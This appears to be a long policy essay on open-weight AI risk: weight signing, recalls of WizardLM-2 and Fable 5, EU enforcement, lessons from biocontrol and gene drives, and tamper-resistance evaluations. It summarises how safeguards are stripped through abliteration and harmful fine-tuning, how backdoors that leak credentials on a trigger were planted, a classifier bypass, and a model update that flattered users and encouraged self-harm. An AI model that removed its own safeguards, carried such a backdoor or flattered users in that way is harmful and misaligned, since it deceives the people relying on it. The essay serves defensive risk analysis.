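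Investigators can also find the results of misuse and trace them back to a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing the Internet Watch Foundation among others, that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Investigators could learn this because offenders share the images. Someone who gets advice on growing a pathogen need not share anything, and even after an attack the police might never learn whether a model had helped. It can be similarly hard for the FDA to tell from an individual report whether a drug caused an injury. But the FDA can also search the health records of large numbers of patients, and nobody keeps comparable records for open weights.

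### Tracing copies and checking what they are

Hugging Face publishes download counts, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Such a figure is hard to convert into a number of users, because an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly, while one person may download it once and pass it to a hundred other people. The count also doesn't identify who now holds copies.

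Public modified versions are easier to study. CBS News found more than 8,000 models by searching for "abliterated", which gives a rough idea of how many models have had their refusals removed. The figure may be too high, because people often upload the same modified model in several compressed sizes. It also leaves out models with other labels, such as "uncensored", and those that people keep on their own machines. Casper and colleagues likewise put the number of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards in the thousands. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it". He sells protection against such things, and "every" may be too strong for obscure models, but an evaluator should expect a version without refusals to follow the release of any popular one. The count doesn't measure how people use these versions, and some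 users just want a model that doesn't refuse harmless requests.

A developer can at least help people check whether their copy of the weights is the original. A short program reduces the weight file to a digital fingerprint, which changes if even one number in the file changes. The developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file is identical to the one the holder of the secret key signed.

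Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to make this check before they test a model's behaviour, because behavioural tests cannot establish what a file is, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The altered model handed over a software project's credentials only when it met a particular trigger, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the backdoor. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A signature check would catch either change if the attacker made it after the developer signed the file.

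A valid signature, however, is no evidence that the model is safe. If the developer trained a backdoor into the model, or trained it on poisoned data, the signature covers the backdoor too. Nor does a signature help anyone find copies, because a fingerprint identifies only the file, not who holds it. If someone removes the model's refusals, the altered file is unsigned but runs just as well.

A certificate still needs the fingerprint, which lets an honest buyer confirm that the certificate applies to the file in hand. The certificate should include it, since the developer's page may disappear. This problem arose in April 2024, when a user compiled a list of copies of older models that a Microsoft-linked team had apparently deleted. *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024) includes a warning that its compiler had not verified that the copies matched the originals.

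### Correcting a flaw in a model that others hold

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, as Casper and colleagues recount, and users of the service got it without doing anything. If OpenAI had found the same flaw in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, it could only have published new weights and asked people to switch to them.

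Many honest users would probably switch if the new file worked as well as the old one. Some would delay because they had fine-tuned the old version and would have to repeat the work. Over several years, most honest users may move to a better model.

A public warning that a certain version has weak safeguards also tells attackers which version to download. Drug warnings rarely have this drawback, since hardly anyone would use a warning about liver damage to harm someone. The Microsoft and Nvidia guidance, as quoted by Help Net Security, acknowledges that adversaries may act on the same information as defenders. Developers could warn the large hosts privately first, much as security researchers do with software flaws, but they cannot privately warn users whose names they don't know.

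Companies that run open models can correct more than the weights. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend keeping separate controls around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limits on how often people can use it, and human oversight. A company can update a filter quickly, while retraining and redistributing a model may lag behind new threats. Updating the filter may be enough for a bank's customer service assistant, but it works because the bank wants the filter.

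### Two attempts to take a model back

On 15 April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of language models. Their announcement on Hugging Face linked to weights under Microsoft's account. Microsoft deleted the models within hours. The next day, the team wrote in a post quoted by Android Authority that they had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process". The missing item was toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces content such as insults, threats and sexual material. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), an employee had told the press that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication. So the researchers had published the models without completing Microsoft's approval procedure.

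Several people had downloaded the WizardLM-2 models before Microsoft withdrew them, and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had moved just as fast. According to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, it kept offering the largest version after the withdrawal under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI described the name as a label for an experimental service, but a simple search for WizardLM would also have missed it. OctoAI noted that the withdrawal increased interest in the model because people assumed it must be toxic.

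More than two years later, copies were still easy to get. One user's upload, listed on Hugging Face as *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, had 9,808 downloads in one month in 2026. It carries the developers' original Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute the model, so Microsoft would have had a weak legal claim against the people who copied it. Featherless, a commercial provider, lists the same upload in its catalogue (*WizardLM-2-8x22B*, 2024).

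The testing company Vijil later ran the missing toxicity test on OctoAI's behalf and found little to worry about. It gave the largest WizardLM-2 model 9,900 prompts. Going by the pass rates that OctoAI published for each category, the model passed about 99% of them, roughly the same as an older chat model from the French company Mistral. The Mistral model on which WizardLM-2 was built passed about 90%. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2 and had an interest in a good result, and a toxicity test reveals little about dangerous knowledge. Still, there is no sign here that the copies caused serious harm, although the same copies would have been in circulation if the test had found something dangerous.

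The suspension of Fable 5 went very differently. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, according to the company's statement of that day. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

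The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. While the model was offline, Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 came back, every user got the new classifier, including any who had hoped to use the bypass. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

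Microsoft acted within hours of releasing its model and the US government took three days to act on Anthropic's, but only the government's action ended access. Anthropic still held the only weights its customers could use, whereas Microsoft had given its weights away. Anthropic's control of the weights also meant that access could be restored if the government was wrong. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and disagreed that a narrow bypass should lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. If Anthropic was right, the mistake was harmful but reversible, since its customers lost access for less than three weeks. The suspension could not take back answers the model had already given.

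In its defence, Anthropic said it had tested the reported technique on other models, including Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic is an interested party, but if this is correct, the directive removed an ability from its customers that anyone could still get elsewhere. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. If a government can recall only closed models, its recalls may push some users towards open ones.

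### What the European Union could order

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93, the Commission may request a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make commitments the provider offers there legally binding. A provider that does not comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

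The legal meaning of recalling published weights is unclear. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal for an "AI system", but not for a model. A recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" the return, removal from service or disabling of a system that deployers already have. A withdrawal aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. If the Commission reads the words the same way for models, a provider could comply by making a serious effort, even if copies survived. This seems the only workable reading, since no provider can retrieve files from strangers' computers. The definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so such a recall would not cover hobbyists.

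The Commission could still have the provider delete the official files, close its own services that run the model in Europe, stop supplying commercial partners and ask known business users to switch. The European Commission explains that the rules bind providers wherever they are established, though a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no business in Europe. But Article 93 is addressed to providers. A hobbyist who uploads an unchanged copy did not develop the model, and the Act's definition of making a model available on the market covers only commercial activity, so the Commission would probably need the host's cooperation or another law to have that copy removed.

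An order would be most effective before the weights are public. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a developer offers partial access, watches for unexpected uses and can still change its plans before a full open release. The Commission could prevent the weights from becoming public if it intervened at that stage. It would have to act quickly, but the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most capable models as small. Such talks are reasonable with a provider that still controls its model, but copies of WizardLM-2 were beyond its provider's control within a few hours.

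### Whether it is worth controlling hosts and regulated users

Hosts matter partly because large models are hard to run. The largest WizardLM-2 that Microsoft released has 141 billion weights. Even compressed to one byte each, they take up 141 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer. Most people therefore use such a model through a company that runs it for them. If those companies drop it, people without the hardware or skill to run it themselves lose access. Casper and colleagues agree that ending service can make a model much less accessible. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes heavier restrictions, but argues that policymakers should recognise that the companies providing access are often in the best position to act.

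Banks, hospitals and other regulated users are easier still to influence, because a supervisor can penalise them for ignoring a warning. Their honest mistakes can hurt many people. Authorities or hosts could also require a valid certificate for continued hosting, so that its expiry would at least have a practical consequence.

Export controls are a more contentious way to apply pressure. Khawam argues that they can still work for open weights at the right chokepoints, where the state can block access because a few companies or officials control it. The clearest chokepoint is the developer, before it publishes the weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If China blocked a release in advance, there would be no public copies to recall.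 Uren also expected Washington to put some Chinese companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them. That could hurt a developer's business and slow its next model, but it would not affect files that people already have.

Just Security argues that attempts to limit access to open models would be "porous and ineffective", and would prefer that authorities decide how each model is released according to its risks. MacCarthy responds to the general pessimism about bans by arguing that safety reviews have no force unless they can keep dangerous models off the market. He is right that failing a review must have consequences for the developer. The most reliable way to ensure this is to refuse the release, which avoids the enforcement problem that worries his opponents.

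After release, controls at hosts don't stop people who have prepared for them. Someone who expects a takedown can download the model first, and the user who listed the deleted WizardLM models was already asking others to upload any copies they had. A well-funded group can buy computers or rent them by the hour. The cloud company knows who is paying but may not know which model the customer is running.

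The value of removing a model from the main hosts depends on the harm. Fraud and abusive images grow with the number of people producing them, so removal could prevent a good deal of harm even if determined users kept copies. With a pandemic pathogen, one successful attempt might be enough to start a pandemic. Ending hosted access might still stop people who cannot run a model themselves, but the greatest concern is people who can run one and lack the biological knowledge it might supply. Experts in biology need its help less, and many people without biology training can rent a computer and follow installation instructions. An evaluator who certifies an open model against biological misuse should therefore assume that such people will have it, whatever the hosts later decide.

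## How releases of living organisms are approved when they cannot be reversed

An insect released to control a weed goes on breeding and spreading, and nobody can collect all its descendants. Governments have nevertheless approved such releases for more than a century. *Biological control of weeds* (Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues, 2018) counts 1,555 deliberate releases through 2012, involving 468 species and 90 countries. Biologists are now developing gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Authorities in both fields may be unable to undo a mistake, so they put most of their effort into deciding beforehand whether to allow a release.

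### Testing what else an insect will eat

A plant that people carry to a new continent often arrives without its natural enemies and may then overrun pastures or rivers. In classical biological control, researchers look for those enemies in the plant's native region and release one where the plant has become a weed. Most of the released species are insects, though some are mites or fungi. The main danger is that they will also attack crops or native plants.

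To estimate that danger, researchers work out the candidate's host range, meaning the set of plants it can live on. They read earlier records of the species and survey plants in its native region. Then they keep the candidate in quarantine and offer it other plants. They cannot test every plant in a country, so they begin with the weed's closest relatives and work outwards to more distant ones. A. J. Wapshere proposed this order in 1974, and it makes sense because specialised insects choose their hosts by traits that related plants tend to share.

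In a no-choice test, the insect must eat the plant being tested or starve, while in a choice test it can also eat the weed. A no-choice test can exaggerate the danger, since a starving insect may eat things it would ignore outdoors, but a choice test can miss a real danger. For example, a seed-eating beetle may become active in the field when the weed has no pods, leaving it only other plants to eat. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, therefore prefer no-choice tests. Researchers also check whether the young can grow to adulthood on the tested plant, because the insect might then persist there without the weed.

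No single result automatically leads to refusal. If a candidate lives on several groups of related plants in its native range, Hinz and colleagues expect that regulators today would reject it wherever close relatives of the weed grow, or at least want genetic tests to check whether it is really several species. But authorities may decide that a laboratory result overstates the danger. South Africa released three leaf beetles against invasive nightshades even though they had developed on eggplant in cages, partly because nobody had recorded them as eggplant pests in their native region. One now damages its target heavily, and its only known attack on eggplant was in a private vegetable patch. *Eriophyid Mites in Classical Biological Control of Weeds* describes a similar outcome in Australia, where a mite released against St John's wort also reproduced on a native relative but had a negligible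 effect on that relative's growth.

In the United States, the Department of Agriculture's plant and animal health service, APHIS, decides whether to approve a release, with advice from a group drawn from several agencies. APHIS expects applicants to contact the group early in their research. The group reviews the list of plants to test and later the petition for release, and USDA APHIS's *TAG-BCAW Manual* (2025) includes a separate comment sheet for each. Reviewing the list separately makes it harder for an applicant to leave out a plant that might count against the release. Canada has its own regulator, and the two countries coordinate their decisions when someone proposes a release in both, according to iBiocontrol's *Classical Weed Biocontrol*.

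### What happened after hundreds of releases

Hinz and colleagues traced 457 species deliberately released against weeds by 2008 and found that 60 (13.1%) had attacked plants other than their targets. Only one of the 29 fungi had done so. Some attacks lasted a few days or weeks, when insects in an outbreak had stripped the weed and fed on whatever grew nearby. About a third of the cases were more serious because the insects could maintain a population on the other plant without the weed.

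In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, Suckling and Sforza (2014) graded the harm to other plants from species released to control weeds, on a five-step scale from minimal to massive. They found that four of the 512 released species (0.8%) had reduced the populations of other plants. Two of the four did the most damage in places where nobody had deliberately introduced them.

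The 0.8% somewhat understates the risk, because the 512 include species that never established themselves and so had little chance to do harm. Suckling and Sforza cite an older estimate that 61% establish, which would make the four about 1.3% of the established species. Many countries also do little monitoring after release. In New Zealand, which probably does the most, 16% of all released species are known to have attacked other plants, compared with 24% of those that researchers have surveyed systematically. Suckling and Sforza think that serious damage would usually have been noticed, which is plausible for New Zealand but less so for countries that cannot afford the surveys.

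Hinz and colleagues also examined whether the evidence before release had pointed to the attacks. They divided the attacks into 132 cases, which break down as follows.

| Evidence before release | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attack foreseeable | 49 |
| Attack foreseeable, but its extent underestimated | 21 |
| Attack not foreseen, and nobody had tested the plant | 58 |
| Attack not foreseen, although researchers had tested the plant | 4 |

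The reviewers judged in hindsight what was foreseeable, so the first two rows don't measure how often applicants gave correct warnings. The 58 cases are more informative, because nearly all the surprises involved plants that researchers had not tested. The tests themselves gave false reassurance in only four cases. In one, New Zealand released a mixture of two moth populations although researchers had tested only one. In another, pollen from the weed landed on sunflowers and stimulated beetles to eat them. None of the four cases involved significant harm to the plants.

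Before about 1960, researchers tested only crops or ran no tests. They then began to test the weed's relatives, mostly those from its region of origin, and started including more plants native to the country of release only from about 1990. The share of released species that caused sustained attacks fell from 12% before 1960 to 1% in 1991–2008. Better tests probably contributed, though stricter rules may also have kept out riskier candidates.

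Strict approval rules can also do harm, because when a regulator refuses a harmless insect, the weed it would have controlled continues to crowd out native plants. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues compared predictions with outcomes for five insects that had successfully controlled weeds in the United States. They found that the tests before release had generally been accurate or had overestimated the danger, yet they doubted that any of the five would be approved today.

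### The weevil that attacked native thistles

The best-known failure is the seed-eating weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus*, released in the United States in 1969 to control musk thistle. It also attacked native thistles, and one of them, *Cirsium canescens*, has declined locally. Population models predict that the weevil will reduce the growth of Pitcher's thistle, which is already threatened. Suckling and Sforza also report declines in native flies that depend on thistle seeds.

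The tests had correctly shown that the weevil was safe for crops. But surveys in Europe had found it on several genera of thistles, and researchers tested it on only one native American species, in feeding trials with adult weevils. The rules didn't require more. Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* notes that the possible impact on native thistles was already known in the 1960s. Control of rangeland weeds had priority, and few decision-makers cared much about native thistles. A more accurate test would probably not have prevented the release unless someone had first decided that native thistles were worth protecting.

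An approval can also have effects far outside the country that grants it. In 1957, the cactus moth was released on Caribbean islands to control native prickly pears that were regarded as weeds. The moth later reached Florida, either by itself or on traded plants, and now threatens a critically endangered cactus there.

### Gene drives and the last reversible step

A gene drive passes from a parent to more than half its offspring, compared with about half for an ordinary gene. In one common design, the drive produces an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. The animal then has the drive on both chromosomes and passes it to nearly all its young.

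If the copying never failed, the drive did its carriers no harm, and mating were random, the share of chromosomes without the drive would be squared in every generation. Starting at 99%, it would fall to 98%, then 96%, then 92%, and after nine generations to less than 1%. Real drives spread less efficiently, because they may weaken their carriers and mutations can make the target site resistant. The speed attracts researchers who want to suppress malaria mosquitoes or stop them from carrying the parasite, but it also makes a small escape dangerous.

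The US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) and WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) both recommend testing in phases. Researchers start in the laboratory and indoor cages, then move to large outdoor cages or a small release in an isolated place such as an island. Larger open releases follow, and later ones may measure whether fewer people fall ill. Monitoring continues after the mosquitoes enter regular use. The National Academies also recommend a preparatory phase in which researchers define their criteria for success. One hypothetical set of criteria requires less than 1% interbreeding with related species over ten generations. At the end of each phase, somebody has to decide whether the evidence justifies moving to the next.

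WHO changes this path for a gene drive that can spread from a few individuals. A hole in an outdoor cage could start a permanent release, so WHO treats the outdoor cage as the first stage of field release in regions where the mosquito lives. The strict decision to go ahead or stop therefore comes before the mosquitoes leave the indoor laboratory. WHO took this idea from the release of exotic insects for biological control. It also advises against ending a small field trial without cause, because researchers would miss the longer-term effects.

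Researchers can design modified genes to limit their spread. Some mosquitoes carry a gene that kills their daughters but has no gene drive to spread it, so it becomes rarer in each generation once releases stop. A split drive has two or more parts that work only together, so it stops spreading as they separate over the generations. With other drives, hybrids of modified and wild mosquitoes survive or reproduce poorly, so whichever type is rarer tends to disappear. These drives spread only if modified mosquitoes exceed a threshold, probably 25% of the population or more, so a few escaped insects would die out.

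Before the first test of a mosquito gene drive meant to last, WHO suggests considering a trial of a self-limiting version. Researchers can learn from such a trial how the mosquitoes survive and mate in the wild, and they can end it by stopping the releases. They would learn less about what a permanent drive would do after fifty generations.

Researchers have also proposed using a second gene drive to reverse the first. The National Academies advise against relying on this alone, because the reversal drive may have unwanted effects and may not restore the ecosystem. They concluded in 2016 that no gene-drive organism was ready for release, and when WHO published its guidance in 2021, no gene-drive mosquito had been tested in the field. The phased path is sensible, but no gene-drive organism had been released under it by then.

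Mosquitoes infected with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that spreads through mosquito populations and makes them less able to carry dengue, have been released in Australia. Before a release, researchers put thousands of infected mosquitoes in an enclosed greenhouse with plants, soil, earthworms and millipedes, and found no sign that the bacterium had passed to anything else. According to the National Academies, later monitoring found infected larvae outside the study area on three occasions. The data were not sufficient to show whether the bacterium had established itself permanently outside the area.

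### What these fields do in place of a recall

An approval in biological control covers a particular insect, ideally from the same population that researchers tested, for use against a particular weed in a particular country. The mixed moths in New Zealand show why the population matters. A weight file's fingerprint identifies the tested object even more precisely. But users change weights on purpose, whereas regulators can expect an insect to keep roughly the same host range. Suckling and Sforza found no significant evidence of insects shifting to new hosts.

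An evaluator of open weights could also begin with the nearest relatives, meaning the changes that people already make to popular models, such as cheap fine-tuning and abliteration, and then test rarer and more expensive changes. Most surprises in biological control came from plants missing from the test list, so an independent group should review the list of planned attacks before testing begins.

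A developer can reverse the early steps of a staged deployment if it runs the model on its own servers, though users at that stage cannot alter the weights as a downloader can. Giving the weights to a few outside testers is more like keeping an organism in an outdoor cage, because a single leak is enough to make the release irreversible. The strict approval decision should therefore come before the weights leave the developer's control, even if the first group of recipients is small.

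Hinz and colleagues could audit past predictions because they had a world catalogue of releases, compiled by biologists including members of their own team, and test results from before many of those releases. Certifiers of AI models could start recording releases and pre-release test results now. They would have an advantage over biologists because anyone can attack the original file again years later to see whether the first evaluators missed something.

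### Where the comparison with model weights fails

An insect's choice of food depends on traits that change slowly, so a host-range test on one thistle is evidence about related plants. Plants don't search for ways to defeat the test, but someone attacking an AI model can read which methods the evaluators tried and look for another. The attack that eventually matters will be one that somebody selected because it works, so the low rate of false reassurance in biological control is very weak evidence about the rate for AI safeguards.

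Mutations that block a gene drive can spread by natural selection, and a mosquito population that becomes resistant stops the drive. By contrast, someone who defeats a model's safeguard makes the dangerous ability available.

AI certifiers also lack the kind of record that biologists have built by comparing hundreds of releases over more than a century. Developers have published thousands of open models, but no comparable catalogue checks predictions made before release against the harm that followed. A beetle released in 2000 was much like one released in 1960, but AI models gain new abilities so quickly that a good record with older ones may offer little reassurance about the next. Even a reliable failure rate would not settle what risk is acceptable. Losing a native thistle is a serious harm, but a society might accept a 0.8% risk of it to control a destructive weed and still refuse the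 same risk of a pandemic.

Living organisms also face limits that weight files do not, since a file needs only storage. An insect needs a suitable climate and something to eat, and many released species die out.

An AI evaluator's task is easier than a biologist's in one respect. A biologist cannot observe an insect in open country without releasing it, and so has to infer its behaviour from cages and from surveys in its native region. Before release, an AI evaluator can attack a copy of the exact file the developer intends to publish, as a hostile user would, as often as the budget allows.

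## What tests before release show about safeguards

Researchers usually test tamper resistance by retraining a safeguarded model for harm, within a fixed attack budget, and measuring how much harmful help it then gives. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model have mostly failed such tests, often against attacks that an individual could afford. Models trained without dangerous material have resisted attack for much longer, though only against some attacks. In a different kind of test, OpenAI assumed that its safeguards would fail and examined how dangerous the model could then become.

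### How a tamper-resistance test works

To test a safeguard against fine-tuning attacks, a tester needs a copy of the safeguarded model, a set of training examples and a training budget. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of examples, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. Testers may state the budget in steps, examples or hours on a particular processor. A careful tester also runs the same attack on the model without its safeguard, because otherwise nobody can tell how much difference the safeguard made.

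How testers measure harm depends on the safeguard. If the model has learned to refuse, the tester sends it harmful requests that were not used in the attack, and a second model grades the answers. StrongREJECT, a widely used grader, scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to the person asking. If the developer tried to remove knowledge instead, the tester gives the model an exam, usually WMDP, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Guessing earns about 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but leave out the dangerous details, so a high score is a warning sign but does not prove that the model could help someone build a weapon.

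Multiple-choice exams are also easy to exploit. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions. In one version of their exam, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and in another they hid the options.

The tester also has to measure general ability, usually with an exam on ordinary subjects, because otherwise a safeguard or an attack could appear to succeed by ruining the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could make a model strongly tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with noise, but the model would then be useless. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without a limit on how much ability a model could lose, some attacks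 produced models that complied with harmful requests but were too incompetent to give much practical help.

### TAR and the reruns that undermined it

In 2024 an attacker could remove most safeguards with a few fine-tuning steps. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build one that would survive hundreds, which they called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They first scrambled how a model processes text related to weapons. A program then simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, measured how much of the unwanted ability came back, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. It repeated this 750 times, while another part of the training kept the model's handling of ordinary text close to what it had been.

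The team then tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights against up to 26 attacks, which varied in their data, learning rates and other settings. Most ran for 500 training steps. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and an average of 35.2% after them, while models with four rival safeguards all ended above 61%. The average understates the risk, because a real attacker needs only one attack to work. TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects by about 10 percentage points, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that it was weaker against some forms of fine-tuning that need fewer computing resources and against some learning rates not used in its training.

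TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After the attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) again attacked the published TAR models and RepNoise, a defence that tries to turn a model's internal representations of harmful material into random noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the two defences were claimed to withstand. The original RepNoise test used the training examples in the same order every time, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful of the five results was almost as harmful as that of the model without the defence.

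TAR could also fail when the testers changed only the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. Across the two defences, results changed markedly with a different version of the fine-tuning program, slightly different settings, or new formatting for the test questions. These changes require little ingenuity, and an attacker might make some of them by accident.

Qi and colleagues set out to check the claim that TAR resisted 28 attackers for up to 5,000 steps. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites their criticism, claims resistance to up to 26 attackers for hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues had recommended limiting claims in this way, giving the example of a burglary rating for safes that promises only 15 minutes' resistance to an expert with a limited set of common tools.

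Other defences besides TAR also do worse when outsiders test them than when their inventors do. Casper and colleagues write that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When outsiders do the testing, the best defences last only several hundred steps, and those that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. This gap can arise even when inventors are careful, because they defend against the attacks they have thought of.

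### Six defences under longer training

These reruns did not show whether a defence would last if its designers had implemented it properly and tested it fairly. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) addressed this question by running the same attack for longer.

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen recent defences and found two broad strategies. Some defences try to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. Others let it work but try to make it ruin the model's general ability, so that the resulting harmful model is useless to the attacker. TAR takes the first approach. In all fifteen, the designers had prepared the model for a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for only a few steps. They predicted that an attacker who kept training would move the weights outside the region that the defence protected.

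They built six of the defences into each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, choosing settings for most of them that reduced harm without losing too much ability. Then they fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, going through the whole set three times in 3,375 steps. They repeated this attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. To see whether and when each defence failed, they saved the model at 21 points in each run and measured its harmfulness and general ability.

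All 72 runs ended with a model that was more harmful than at release, but the increase on the StrongREJECT scale varied widely, from 0.022 to 0.520, with a mean of 0.372. The clearest failure was on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the defences made almost no difference. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
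|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

With the Vaccine safeguard, the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one the developer had released. CTRAP is meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy a model's general ability, but on Zephyr the attack removed only about an eighth of it. VAA trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change a little, and concentrates on the examples where the refusals are weakest. It did better than the other two. On Qwen3, the attack removed so much of the model's ability that the attacker may not have wanted the result.

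VAA on Zephyr was the only defence that kept harmfulness low throughout, and it did so at all three learning rates. But the defended Zephyr started with a general ability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version. A developer would have had to release a much worse model to get this protection, and honest users could have chosen another one.

The other defences didn't always delay the attack much either. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, at about the same stage as in the undefended model.

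Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. They ran each attack once, with one seed and one set of harmful examples. They measured general ability with only 600 questions, which they had also used to choose the defences' settings. They did not test any defences that work mainly by removing harmful information from the model's internal representations. Three passes through 9,000 examples is still a small amount of training, so VAA might fail on Zephyr too if somebody trained for longer.

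### Searching for the attack that works

An attacker can also try many settings and keep the best result. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a toolkit that does this automatically. They applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open models and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing. Then they recorded the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general exam.

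All 21 models, including five with special defences such as TAR, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Hossain and colleagues tested the versions of those five that the defences' inventors had published, so errors in recreating the defences cannot explain the failures. The 0.74 figure is not comparable with the scores in *A Few Steps Further*, which used different requests and attacks.

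Taking the worst of so many attempts is fair to the defence because nobody can lock an attacker out of a file on his own computer, the way a bank locks out a customer after several wrong passwords. He can also check each attempt in private, and if he succeeds, he can publish the altered model so that nobody else has to repeat the search. The limit on lost ability matters more to the result. When Hossain and colleagues raised it from 10% to 20%, some models became noticeably more harmful. An attacker who wants help with only one task might accept the larger loss.

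Some attacks need no fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested two of them against TAR and against SEAM, a defence that tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. One was abliteration, which edits the weights directly. The other manipulates only the text that the model continues.

A Llama 3.1 model with SEAM complied with at most 2% of harmful requests on three benchmarks before any attack, and with 73% to 96% after abliteration. TAR held up better, but compliance still rose from 5% to 26% on one benchmark and from 4% to more than 60% on another. On the third, compliance with TAR was already 29% before the attack, and the paper's tables give both 33% and 77% as the rate after abliteration. Manipulating the text alone raised compliance much less in these models.

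Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of up to 96 variants of the edit worked on a request, which favours the attacker. So they also tried smaller searches, in which ten well-chosen variants achieved on average 85% of the full success rate. When they added abliteration to the attacks simulated in training a defence, the success rates fell by only 10% to 20%.

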